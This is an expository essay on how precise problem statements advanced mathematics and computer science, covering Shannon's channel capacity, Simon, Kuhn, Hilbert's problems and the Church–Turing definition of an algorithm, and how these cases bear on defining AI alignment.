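# Problem formulation as a driver of progress in mathematics and computer science, and its lessons for AI alignment

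## What it means to state a problem precisely

In mathematics and computer science, formulating a problem means turning a general aim into a question exact enough that competent people would agree on what counts as an answer. Several research fields each took shape around one such question. Communication engineers, for example, had long wanted to make messages survive noise on a telegraph or telephone line. In 1948 Claude Shannon asked instead for the highest rate at which a sender can transmit while making the probability of error as small as desired. Engineers now call this rate the channel capacity.

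On a line that flips one binary digit in ten, an engineer can cut the error rate to 2.8% by sending every digit three times and having the receiver take a majority vote. Sending each digit five times brings it below 1%. By the older aim this scheme succeeds, as does any other that reduces errors at all. By Shannon's wording it does badly, because the number of message digits per digit sent falls to a third, then to a fifth, and approaches zero as the error rate does.

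When the goal is to find the highest achievable rate, researchers can rank any two schemes and measure how far the better one falls short. They can also try to prove that no scheme can do better, which would tell them when to stop. The work can be divided between strangers who need to agree only on the problem, with one looking for a better code and another for a proof of the limit. The vaguer goal of getting messages through intact allows none of this. But the precise statement leaves out delay and the cost of equipment.

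AI alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is still mostly an informal goal that has not been stated as a precise problem.

### Conjectures, definitions, lists and programmes

People use the word "problem" for at least four things. A conjecture is a claim that is either true or false, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A formal definition is a mathematical condition that stands in for an informal idea. For example, a function is continuous at a point if its output stays within any chosen positive distance of its value there whenever the input is close enough to the point. A list of problems is one person's or group's selection of open questions, such as David Hilbert's famous twenty-three of 1900. A research programme is a direction of work with shared methods and hopes but no single result that would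 complete it. In the Langlands programme, for example, mathematicians have looked for links between number theory and harmonic analysis since the late 1960s.

Conjectures, definitions, problem lists and research programmes are worth distinguishing mainly because they fail in different ways. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture. A definition can't be refuted because it makes no claim, so at worst it fails to capture the idea people had in mind. A list of problems can be poorly chosen even if every problem on it is clear. A research programme usually fails because people stop working on it.

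They also depend on one another. Nobody could ask for the highest rate of communication before someone had defined "rate". So a historian who credits a field's success to "a good problem" may be crediting a definition, the question that the definition made possible, or the prestige of whoever drew up the list of problems. Each would carry a quite different lesson for a field that wants to repeat the success.

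### Some terms, with sorting as the example

A few ideas from mathematics and computer science recur in all the cases. Sorting a list of numbers is a small problem that illustrates most of them.

Suppose a programmer defines the task of sorting a list as "the output must be in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this definition. Fit is how well a formal definition captures the informal idea that people cared about, and here it is poor. Adding "and must contain exactly the items of the input" fixes the problem. But no theorem can prove that the new definition fits, because the idea it has to match is informal. People have to judge the fit by examining the definition and trying odd cases against it.

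Once people have accepted the definition, judgement matters much less. If a sorting program leaves even one list out of order, the program is wrong, however sure its author was. That list is an external check, meaning something outside the researcher, such as a proof, a counterexample or an experiment, that can show an answer to be wrong.

Matching bounds are a proof that a level of performance is reachable and a proof that no method can do better. For example, five different numbers can be in $5! = 120$ orders. Each comparison of two numbers has two outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most $2^6 = 64$ orders, and no method that sorts by comparing pairs can always finish in six. A known method always finishes in seven, so seven is the minimum. For $n$ items, the same counting argument gives a lower bound of $\log_2 (n!)$ comparisons.

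A reduction is a method that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. For example, finding duplicates in a list reduces to sorting it, because sorting puts equal items next to each other, where comparing neighbours finds them. A proof that no fast method exists for finding duplicates would therefore also show that none exists for sorting.

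A claim about a problem's difficulty can be worst-case, covering every input, or average-case, covering typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. One simple version of quicksort takes the first item of a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats this on each part. It makes 499,500 comparisons on a thousand numbers that are already in order, but about 11,000 on average when the numbers are randomly shuffled. The distinction also matters for hardness proofs about AI. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews proofs that checking even simple properties of neural networks is intractable in general, and uses them to argue against any general procedure for certifying alignment. He adds that these are worst-case results, which leave open whether a particular restricted system is hard to check.

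A barrier result is a proof that a whole family of methods cannot settle a given question. Geometry has a good example. For many centuries mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami published models of a geometry in which the other axioms hold and the parallel postulate fails, so no such derivation could exist. A barrier result does not answer the original question, but it saves people from continuing to try methods that cannot work.

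### Simon on structure

What does a statement have to contain before a solver can get to work on it? Herbert Simon, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), took this up because he wanted to know whether the AI programs of his day could ever handle problems that looked hopelessly loose. People at the time defined an ill-structured problem only by what it lacked, much as they define a UFO. Simon doubted that anyone could formally define the well-structured kind either. He collected six characteristics instead, and called a problem well structured to the extent that it has them:

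1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply the test.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and everything in between in some "problem space".
3. That space also represents the moves from one state to another, both the legal moves and those the solver might merely consider.
4. It can hold anything the solver may learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
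6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon's examples show how hard this standard is to meet. Even finding a proof in formal logic can fall short of it. A machine can check every step, but a mathematician may find the proof by reasoning about the logical system from outside, or by analogy with another proof, and nobody listed those resources in advance. Chess has a well-defined best move in principle, but in practice a player has to settle for the move that scores highest on some approximate evaluation, and the opponent's reply then changes the problem. (Chess programs were weak in 1973 and now beat every human player, but they too search with approximate evaluations.) Simon described chess as well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

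Designing a house is towards the other end. The architect starts with no definite test of a good design and no limit on the materials or forms to consider. Even a careful model fails to predict how the finished building will behave, and Simon mentions that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked. The architect copes by breaking the job into pieces with definite requirements. For the heating system, these are an indoor temperature, a minimum outdoor temperature and a figure for heat loss through the walls. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments each worked on a fairly well-structured part, and conflicts between the parts appeared only when the drawings were combined. He saw a danger that the solution to one piece can undo another without anyone noticing, and that a requirement nobody thinks of at the right moment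 is left out of the design.

Simon concluded that the world presents almost no well-structured problems. Problems become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver, and how definite they are then depends partly on the solver's power. He granted that a great deal of effort goes into giving problems structure, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. But he thought it went too far to say that the preparation is the real intellectual work and the rest is routine. If that were true, he argued, a person who had worked out how to represent one task would find no difficulty in any later task of the same sort, which is plainly false.

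### Kuhn on puzzles

Thomas Kuhn drew a similar picture from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he compared "normal science", the everyday research of a settled field, to puzzle-solving. A puzzle in his sense needs rules that limit both the acceptable answers and the steps towards them. A jigsaw solution, for example, must use every piece, plain side down, with no gaps, so a child who scatters the pieces into a pretty picture has not solved it. Physics has had similar rules. In the eighteenth century, scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances. Kuhn thought this would have replaced the puzzle with a new one. Scientists kept the rules, and in 1750 one of them found how to apply them successfully.

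This is close to Simon's first three characteristics, but Kuhn also required assurance that a solution exists, which is not on Simon's list. If someone mixes pieces from two different jigsaws, the rules stay as clear as before, but failure no longer shows a lack of skill. Kuhn gave a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of pressing problems that are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He did not count importance among the criteria for a good puzzle.

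Kuhn argued that a field's paradigm, its shared achievements and assumptions, gives its members a criterion for choosing problems they can expect to solve. They tend to reject other problems as metaphysical or as another field's concern. This is one reason normal science seems to move so fast, but it can also cut a community off from socially important questions that do not fit the form of a puzzle. We should therefore expect fields with precisely stated problems to progress quickly even if the precision contributed little, since both may come from choosing problems that were ready to be solved.

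He also denied that explicit rules have to come first. Scientists can agree that Newton solved a group of problems and still disagree about which abstract features made his solution good. They learn from the solved example and extract the rules later, if at all. On this view, an exact problem statement might result from a field's progress as easily as cause it.

### AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This includes cases where people cannot check the results directly, for instance because the system knows more about the subject than they do. Two failures recur. Developers may specify an objective that only imperfectly captures what they want, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training data but leads to the wrong behaviour on new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these as goal misspecification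 and goal misgeneralisation, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the alignment problem in much the same way.

Many researchers would object to that definition. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation between two things and compare what different researchers put on each side. Some want a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions. Others want deployed systems, considered in their social setting, to meet an external moral standard. Still others want whatever very capable future systems optimise for to be compatible with humans staying in charge. These aims can conflict. Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, is progress for people who care about task performance. People who worry about takeover may not welcome it unless it comes with specific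 countermeasures, because it makes the system more competent. The paper argues from examples like this one and does not measure how often the aims conflict in practice, but the examples do give a reason to ask which meaning of alignment a proposed test serves.

Much current research narrows "alignment" to behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. It also borrows two terms from systems engineering. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means making sure that the specification, and the system built on it, meet the needs of users, developers or society. The program that returned an empty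 list would pass verification against its first definition but fail validation, and making a specification more exact does not by itself ensure that it meets those needs.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) tries to define the value alignment problem by its structure. He borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, which describes one party acting on behalf of another, and argues that acknowledging the importance of values is not enough to decide which ones should guide a system.

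Even the meaning of "as intended" can shift unless someone fixes it beforehand. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, it would have counted as aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm, a critic who judged by consequences could relabel the system as misaligned decades afterwards. He concludes that the target has to be set before the outcome, which is a version of Simon's demand for a definite test. His larger claim is that human values are too varied and changeable to supply one fixed target. That may well be right, and it would rule out a single exact statement of the whole problem. It affects exact statements of parts of the problem much less, since Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

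On Simon's account, starting out vague does not count against alignment, because nearly every problem starts that way and preparation later makes some of them precise. The history of the fields where this happened bears on how a precise statement speeds up research, and on whether the conditions that let it do so in those fields also hold in alignment.

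## Hilbert's problems and the definition of an algorithm

In August 1900 David Hilbert, then the leading mathematician in Germany, gave a lecture in Paris on the problems he thought mathematicians should work on in the new century. His friend Hermann Minkowski had suggested the subject, saying that people might still be talking about such a speech decades later. Hilbert had time to present only ten problems. The published text, *Mathematical Problems* (1900), contains twenty-three and begins with his views on what makes a good problem.

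Hilbert wanted a problem to be clear, since complicated statements put people off, and hard enough to tempt a mathematician without being completely out of reach. He also required that a solution could be proved correct in a finite number of steps from exactly stated hypotheses, which is close to Simon's definite test. Kuhn's further condition was assurance that a solution exists, which Hilbert could offer only as a conviction. He believed that mathematicians could settle every definite problem, either by answering it or by proving that no answer of the kind they wanted is possible. They had settled the ancient problem of squaring the circle in the second way.

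Hilbert admitted that nobody can reliably judge a problem's value in advance, because it depends on what science later gains from it, but he thought that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain. One of his examples was Fermat's claim that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is above 2. Hilbert credited it with leading Ernst Kummer to "ideal numbers", which became central to number theory. He chose his examples from problems that had worked out, and this one may not belong among them, because the historian Harold Edwards later argued that Kummer came to ideal numbers mainly through a different question, the higher reciprocity laws.

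### How a list affects a field

A young mathematician in 1900 had many open questions to choose from and little idea which were worth years of work. Hilbert's list offered an eminent colleague's opinion on which to choose. The historian of mathematics Jeremy Gray describes how Sergei Bernstein travelled from Paris to Göttingen in 1904 to present his solution to part of the nineteenth problem, on whether certain equations from physics and geometry have only very smooth solutions.

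The list also increased the reward for solving the problems on it. Hermann Weyl, Hilbert's best student, said that anyone who solved one entered the "honours class" of mathematicians. According to Gray, Ludwig Bieberbach worked on the eighteenth problem for the fame it could bring, and solved part of it within about a decade of Hilbert's lecture. Paul Cohen won a Fields Medal more than sixty years after the lecture for work that bore directly on the first problem.

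The problem also gave number theorists a shared vocabulary. They now speak of "Hilbert's tenth problem over" a given number system, and other specialists know which question they mean. This makes it easier for researchers who don't know each other to compare results and see which cases remain open.

### How the twenty-three stand now

The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) reviews all twenty-three and gives each a label.

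| Label | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 7 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 | 5 |
| It's complicated | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 | 7 |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 | 3 |
| Too vague | 4 | 1 |

Part of the eighth problem may already have been solved. It includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof that he had developed with an AI system. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists certified both the statement and the proof a day later, but according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis.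 The eighth problem also includes Goldbach's conjecture, so it would remain partly open even if the proof is correct.

Only seven of the problems have the plain label "resolved", and part of the reason is that Hilbert's twenty-three differ so much in kind.

The third was sharp and fell at once. In the plane, one can cut any polygon into finitely many pieces and rearrange them into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert suspected that this fails for solids. He also said what would prove it: two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) with equal bases and equal heights that no amount of cutting can turn into each other. His student Max Dehn found a proof before the written lecture had appeared. In modern form, the argument attaches a number to each solid. For every edge, take its length $\ell$ and the angle $\theta$ between the two faces that meet there, and compute

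$$D = \sum_{\text{edges}} \ell \, f(\theta),$$

where $f$ is a rule that turns angles into numbers so that $f(\alpha+\beta)=f(\alpha)+f(\beta)$ and $f(180^\circ)=0$. Cutting a solid does not change the total. A cut through an old edge divides either its length or its angle between the pieces, and the angles around any new edge add up to 180° or 360°, which contribute nothing.

The tetrahedron with corners $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ has three angles of 90° and three of about 54.7°. The 54.7° angle is not a rational multiple of 180°, so we can choose $f$ to be 1 at that angle. The three edges with that angle have length $\sqrt2$, so $D = 3\sqrt2$. The tetrahedron with corners $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ has a congruent base and the same height, but its angles are 45°, 60° and 90°. Since $f$ must be zero at all three, $D = 0$. The two values of $D$ differ,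 so the first tetrahedron cannot be cut into pieces that form the second.

Dehn succeeded quickly, probably as much because the problem was easy as because it was clear. According to Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run*, someone had already solved it before Hilbert posed it, but the work was still unpublished.

In his fourth problem, Hilbert asked mathematicians to construct and study geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path between two points but some of Euclid's other axioms fail. He did not say what would count as completing the study. Mathematicians now consider the question too vague to have a clear resolution, though the Simons Foundation adds that it has inspired research.

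Hilbert got part of his twelfth problem wrong. The problem starts from Leopold Kronecker's theorem that every abelian extension of the rational numbers lies inside a system generated by roots of unity, the complex numbers with some power equal to 1. An abelian extension is a number system made by adding the roots of equations whose symmetries can be applied in any order with the same result. Hilbert wanted to know which functions supply the needed numbers when the starting point is a larger system than the rationals. For the simplest such systems, he named values that do not suffice, and he expected the proof to be not very difficult. According to the Simons Foundation, the mistakes in his statement probably delayed progress. Teiji Takagi, who had studied under Hilbert, published the crucial general theory of abelian extensions in 1920. Yet the problem also helped give rise to class field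 theory, now a major branch of algebra, so a wrong statement can still point people to a productive area.

The sixth and twenty-third problems are research programmes. The sixth is to axiomatize physics, and the Simons Foundation lists successes from classical mechanics in 1903 to fluid dynamics in 2025 without expecting the work to end. The twenty-third is to develop the calculus of variations further. Hilbert had just said that definite and special problems attract people most and have the most lasting influence, so he introduced this one almost apologetically. He included it because he thought the subject deserved more appreciation.

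Even when a problem has a definite answer, mathematicians can accept a wrong one for decades, because a proof is an external check only if somebody checks it properly. Josip Plemelj published a solution to Hilbert's twenty-first problem in 1908, and mathematicians believed it until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in about 1990. Three mathematicians solved the main form of the fifth problem in the early 1950s. Jean-Pierre Serre, who had badly wanted to solve it as a young man, later said that their solution had all but killed the subject.

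### What the list missed

Ivor Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, compares Hilbert's list with the mathematics of its day. The list contains no problems from matrix theory, mathematical statistics or mathematical logic. He excuses these omissions because the three subjects, though their basic ideas existed by 1900, were not yet part of ordinary mathematics. They grew from the 1920s onwards and then helped to solve several of Hilbert's problems.

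The absence of functional analysis, which treats whole functions as points in a space, surprised him more. Hilbert failed to foresee this subject even though mathematicians were already moving towards it in the 1890s and he was working intensively on it himself within a few years. The "Hilbert space" of quantum mechanics comes from that work. He also left out electromagnetism, then a major area of applied mathematics.

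### The tenth problem and the missing definition

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which we seek whole-number solutions. For example, $x^2+y^2=5$ has the solution $x=1$ and $y=2$, while $x^2+y^2=3$ has none. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in finitely many operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution.

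Such a process exists for equations in one unknown. For example, any whole-number solution of $x^3-4x+15=0$ must divide 15, so it is enough to try $\pm1$, $\pm3$, $\pm5$ and $\pm15$, and $-3$ works. We can recognize this as a process without defining the word. With several unknowns, we can still try every combination of whole numbers in turn. That search eventually stops if there is a solution, but if there is none, it runs forever without ever establishing that.

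If the method Hilbert hoped for had existed, someone could have written it down and others could have checked it without a formal definition of a method. But to show that no method exists, one has to prove something about all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of. In 1900 mathematicians had only an intuitive idea of what a method was, so the tenth problem was too imprecise for a negative answer, which turned out to be the correct one.

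The need for a definition came mostly from a broader question. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". They wanted a procedure that takes any statement in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists") and decides whether it is true under every interpretation of its symbols. Such a procedure could also decide mechanically whether a statement follows from a given finite list of axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a proof that if an algorithm can list all the theorems of a consistent system, some truths of arithmetic are not among them. This damaged Hilbert's larger hopes but did not answer the 1928 question, because there might still be a procedure for deciding which statements are provable.

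### Church, Turing and the question of fit

Two people answered it independently in 1936, and each had to define a procedure first.

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, had invented a notation called the lambda calculus, in which every calculation is done by substituting one expression into another. The number 2 becomes the instruction "apply a given function twice". To add 2 and 3, one applies the function three times and then twice more. Church proposed that the functions people can calculate by a definite method are exactly those that this notation can express. He had some support for this, because Gödel had given a different definition, based on systems of equations, that turned out to cover the same functions. Church and his student Stephen Kleene had proved this equivalence, but Gödel was still not convinced of Church's proposal.

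Alan Turing, at Cambridge, began with a person calculating on squared paper. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has finitely many states of mind. The current state of mind and the symbols in view together determine the next small step. Turing described a machine that does no more than this. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one of finitely many symbols, and it reads one square at a time. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In an appendix, Turing showed that his machines compute the same functions that can be expressed in Church's notation.

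No theorem can show that these definitions capture the informal idea of a procedure, for the reason given earlier about sorting, but their agreement is evidence that they do. If each definition had been somewhat arbitrary, people who started from substitution, from equations and from a clerk with a pencil should have arrived at three different classes of functions. Making the machine more elaborate does not change the class either. For example, a Turing machine with one tape can compute every function that a machine with ten tapes can.

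Agreement between definitions is limited evidence that they are right, since they can all miss the same thing. Gödel already knew that Church's definition matched his own, but he accepted it only after Turing's analysis gave a reason why it would cover anything a person could do by rote. Further evidence is that in ninety years nobody has produced a method that people recognise as mechanical and that a Turing machine cannot carry out. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that the definition fits the informal idea of a mechanical method. It concerns only what a machine can compute eventually, and a later definition addressed which computations are fast enough to be useful.

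### Programs that nobody can predict

Once Turing had defined an algorithm, he could prove that some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. The usual modern version of his proof shows this for the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop.

Suppose a program $H$ always determines correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then use $H$ to write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ stops when its input is its own text. $D$ loops forever if $H$ outputs yes and stops if $H$ outputs no. So if $D$ stops on its own text, $H$ must have output no, and if it runs forever, $H$ must have output yes. $H$ is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

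Turing then showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of logic that is provable exactly when the machine does a certain thing that no procedure can predict in general. A procedure that solved the *Entscheidungsproblem* could be used to predict it, so no such procedure exists. This kind of argument, called a reduction, became the standard way to prove that a task is impossible.

### From machines to equations

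The same strategy settled the tenth problem 34 years later. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, retell the proof, which depends on how much a polynomial equation can describe.

Call a set of whole numbers Diophantine if there is a polynomial $P$ such that $a$ belongs to the set exactly when

$$P(a, y_1, \dots, y_m) = 0$$

has a solution in whole numbers $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The perfect squares are Diophantine because of the equation $a - y^2 = 0$. So are the numbers from zero upwards, because by a theorem of Lagrange each of them is a sum of four squares and no negative number is.

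A program can list the members of any Diophantine set by trying all values of the unknowns. Martin Davis conjectured around 1950 that the converse is also true: every set a program can list is Diophantine. This would imply that no procedure could solve Hilbert's problem. If all programs are numbered, a program can list those that stop when given their own number by running them all side by side and noting which have stopped. By the conjecture there would be a polynomial $P$ for this set, and any procedure that could tell which of the equations $P(a, y_1, \dots, y_m)=0$ have solutions would also tell which of these programs stop, which no procedure can do.

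By 1960 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had proved this for equations that may have unknowns in the exponent, such as $2^x + y = z^2$. To remove the exponents, they needed an ordinary polynomial that captures the relation between $n$ and $2^n$. Robinson had been looking for something of this kind since about 1950, and some mathematicians doubted that it existed. Polynomials seem to grow too slowly for this, because $2^n$ eventually outgrows every power of $n$.

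In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, aged 22, found a polynomial that does the same for the Fibonacci numbers, which also grow exponentially. Robinson had already shown that a relation of this type was enough. Later versions of the proof use a Pell equation such as $x^2-3y^2=1$. Its positive solutions begin $(2,1)$, $(7,4)$, $(26,15)$, $(97,56)$, and $y$ grows by a factor of nearly four at each step. If $y_n$ is the value of $y$ in the $n$-th solution, the difficulty is to recover the position $n$ from the size of the numbers without using an exponent. This is possible partly because $y_m$ divides $n$ whenever $y_m^2$ divides $y_n$. For example, $y_2^2 = 16$ divides $y_8 = 10{,}864$, and $y_2 = 4$ divides 8. Divisibility is easy to write as a polynomial equation, so facts like this let a polynomial describe the position.

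So no algorithm can decide every Diophantine equation. This is a worst-case result, so algorithms may still exist for particular classes of equations. Koymans and Pagano report that most experts expect one to exist for equations in two unknowns. The result still settles the tenth problem by the standard Hilbert set in 1900, which allowed for proofs of impossibility, though his wording of the problem shows that he did not expect one.

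### Other number systems

The problem becomes decidable if the unknowns can be any complex numbers. Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth* (2025) describes the search for which number systems make it decidable. The natural next cases are rings of integers, which extend the whole numbers with certain irrational or imaginary numbers. One example consists of the integers, $\sqrt2$, and every number built from them by adding and multiplying.

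The old proof fails there because equations gain unwanted solutions. In the whole numbers, $y=x^2$ defines the perfect squares. If $\sqrt2$ is allowed, $x=\sqrt2$ gives $y=2$, which is not a perfect square, so the equation no longer describes the same computation. To fix this, mathematicians add equations that force $x$ to be an ordinary whole number. For many rings they did this with Pell equations. For the rest they needed an elliptic curve, given by an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, with infinitely many solutions whose overall structure does not grow in the larger number system. Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin showed in 2010 that suitable curves exist if a famous unproved conjecture is true.

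Koymans and Pagano removed that assumption in 2024. They started from a simple curve and altered it by a number built from four primes, then used combinatorics to show that suitable primes always exist. Their theorem covers every infinite number system that one can build from finitely many elements by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Less than two months later, a second team announced another proof for all rings of integers, using a different kind of equation. That proof appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Rank stability in quadratic extensions and Hilbert's tenth problem* (2026). Bayer and David note in *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) that the question is still open for the rational numbers.

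### Later lists and prizes

The Weil conjectures, which André Weil published in 1949, are much more closely related to one another than Hilbert's problems are. They all concern the number of solutions an equation has in finite number systems, such as arithmetic modulo a prime. For example, if a curve has the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$ modulo a prime $p$ and the cubic has no repeated root, the number of solutions (counting one extra "point at infinity") differs from $p+1$ by at most $2\sqrt p$. Modulo 5, the curve $y^2=x^3+x+1$ has 9 points, which differs from $p+1=6$ by 3, within the limit of about 4.5. Weil had already proved the case of curves, and he conjectured similar laws for equations in more variables. He also saw that these laws would follow from a version of cohomology, a tool from topology, that worked for finite number systems. Alexander Grothendieck and others built such a theory, and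 Pierre Deligne completed the proof in the 1970s. Of all these cases, the Weil conjectures show the clearest connection between a conjecture and new mathematical tools, perhaps because Weil indicated what sort of tool would work.

Stephen Smale drew up a list of eighteen problems in 1998, after Vladimir Arnold asked several mathematicians to propose problems for the next century. Two years later the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. Both lists contain the Riemann hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, P versus NP, and a question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The overlap suggests such lists largely record what experts already agree is important.

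An article in Scientific American compares Hilbert's list to a term paper thrown together at the last minute. The Clay problems look professional by comparison, with official descriptions and detailed rules. The article partly defends Hilbert, since working out the right question was often the most valuable work his vaguer problems prompted. A prize committee can't easily leave its problems that vague, because it has to be able to decide when one has been solved and the prize should be paid.

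There is little sign so far that the prize money matters. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers of 2002 and 2003 and turned the prize down. He had built on a method that Richard Hamilton introduced in 1982, long before the prize existed. More recently, AI companies have taken up the problems, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

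### Did Hilbert's list cause the progress?

Gray believes that Hilbert's problems very quickly led young mathematicians to create the future Hilbert had imagined, and he traces much of the modern theory of partial differential equations to the nineteenth problem. But he also reports that most of Hilbert's many students did not work on the problems, which is a reason to doubt that the list had this effect. The students were more often drawn to Hilbert space, which was not on the list.

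Grattan-Guinness is more sceptical. The lecture made little impression, and an observer reported "a rather desultory discussion" afterwards. Two weeks later Hilbert wrote to a friend about the congress without mentioning his talk. Henri Poincaré, his only real rival, never explicitly tackled any of the problems and did not mention them in his own 1908 survey of the future of mathematics. The written version did spread in French and English soon after the lecture. Grattan-Guinness also suspects that the list's glamour distorted priorities in the following century. If so, some of the progress on Hilbert's problems came from effort diverted from other work, and counting solved problems would overstate the list's benefit.

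One could try to measure the list's influence by comparing its problems with equally prominent ones that Hilbert left off. He praised Fermat's last theorem and the three-body problem in his introduction but listed neither, and the omission did not hold back work on them much. Karl Sundman found a solution of a kind to the three-body problem by 1912, although it was useless for calculation, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in the 1990s. But both problems were already famous, so they are weak evidence of what the list did for more obscure questions. The list's influence is also hard to separate from Hilbert's own, because he supervised dozens of doctoral students and would have steered people towards his favourite questions without it.

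The evidence is better for individual problems. Julia Robinson recalled that every year, when she blew out the candles on her birthday cake, she wished for a solution to the tenth problem. Bernstein and Bieberbach also worked on questions as Hilbert had posed them. Turing took up the *Entscheidungsproblem* after Max Newman explained it in a lecture course at Cambridge in 1935. That link is unusually direct, but the *Entscheidungsproblem* dates from 1928 and was not on Hilbert's list.

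## Shannon's channel capacity

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, needed a definition before he could prove a limit, just as Turing had. In a single paper, he defined the information a noisy line carries and found how much it can carry at most. Engineers therefore knew the limit from the start, but they took about fifty years to learn to build equipment that came close to it.

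### What engineers had before 1948

Before Shannon's work, people saw the telegraph, telephone, radio and television as quite distinct, according to Scientific American's *Claude E. Shannon*. Engineers knew that redundancy, such as repeating a message, protects against noise. But Effros and Poor (2017) report in *Claude Shannon* that many thought an ever smaller error rate would take ever more redundancy, forcing the transmission rate towards zero. This is true of repetition, so the belief was reasonable.

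Shannon built on two papers from the 1920s. In 1924 Harry Nyquist found that the speed of a telegraph grows with the logarithm of the number of current levels the sender can use. In 1928 Ralph Hartley proposed the logarithm of the number of possible messages as a measure of information. A teleprinter symbol chosen from 32 carries $\log_2 32 = 5$ binary digits, or bits, and ten such symbols carry 50. Without the logarithm, ten symbols would count as $32^{10}$ possibilities, a much less convenient number for comparing two lines.

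In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set out to account for two factors missing from earlier papers, the effect of noise and the savings possible because some messages are more likely than others.

### Leaving out meaning

Shannon described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He acknowledged that messages often have meaning, but called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The designer of a telephone system doesn't know what people will say on it, so the system has to work for every message they might choose.

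Shannon's decision to leave out meaning made the problem much easier. A theory that covered meaning would have had to describe what the recipient already knows and cares about, which differs between a share price and a love letter. Without meaning, an engineer needs only the set of possible messages and their probabilities. The same theory can then cover text, speech and television pictures, and anyone can check whether a system worked by comparing the message sent with the message received.

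Shannon kept the statistics of language because they affect how much a sender can shorten a message. Morse code already used a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what we write.

The drawback of Shannon's formulation was that it gave "information" a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one. A page of random letters contains more information in Shannon's sense than a page of a novel, because it is harder to predict and so takes more digits to send. This definition suits engineers but seems odd to nearly everyone else. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, recalls that many early writers on the theory did not really understand it.

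### Entropy

Suppose a source produces symbols with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Shannon measured the uncertainty about the next symbol by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

If all $n$ symbols are equally likely, this is Hartley's $\log_2 n$. If one symbol is certain, it is zero.

For example, let a source produce A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is

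$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits.}$$

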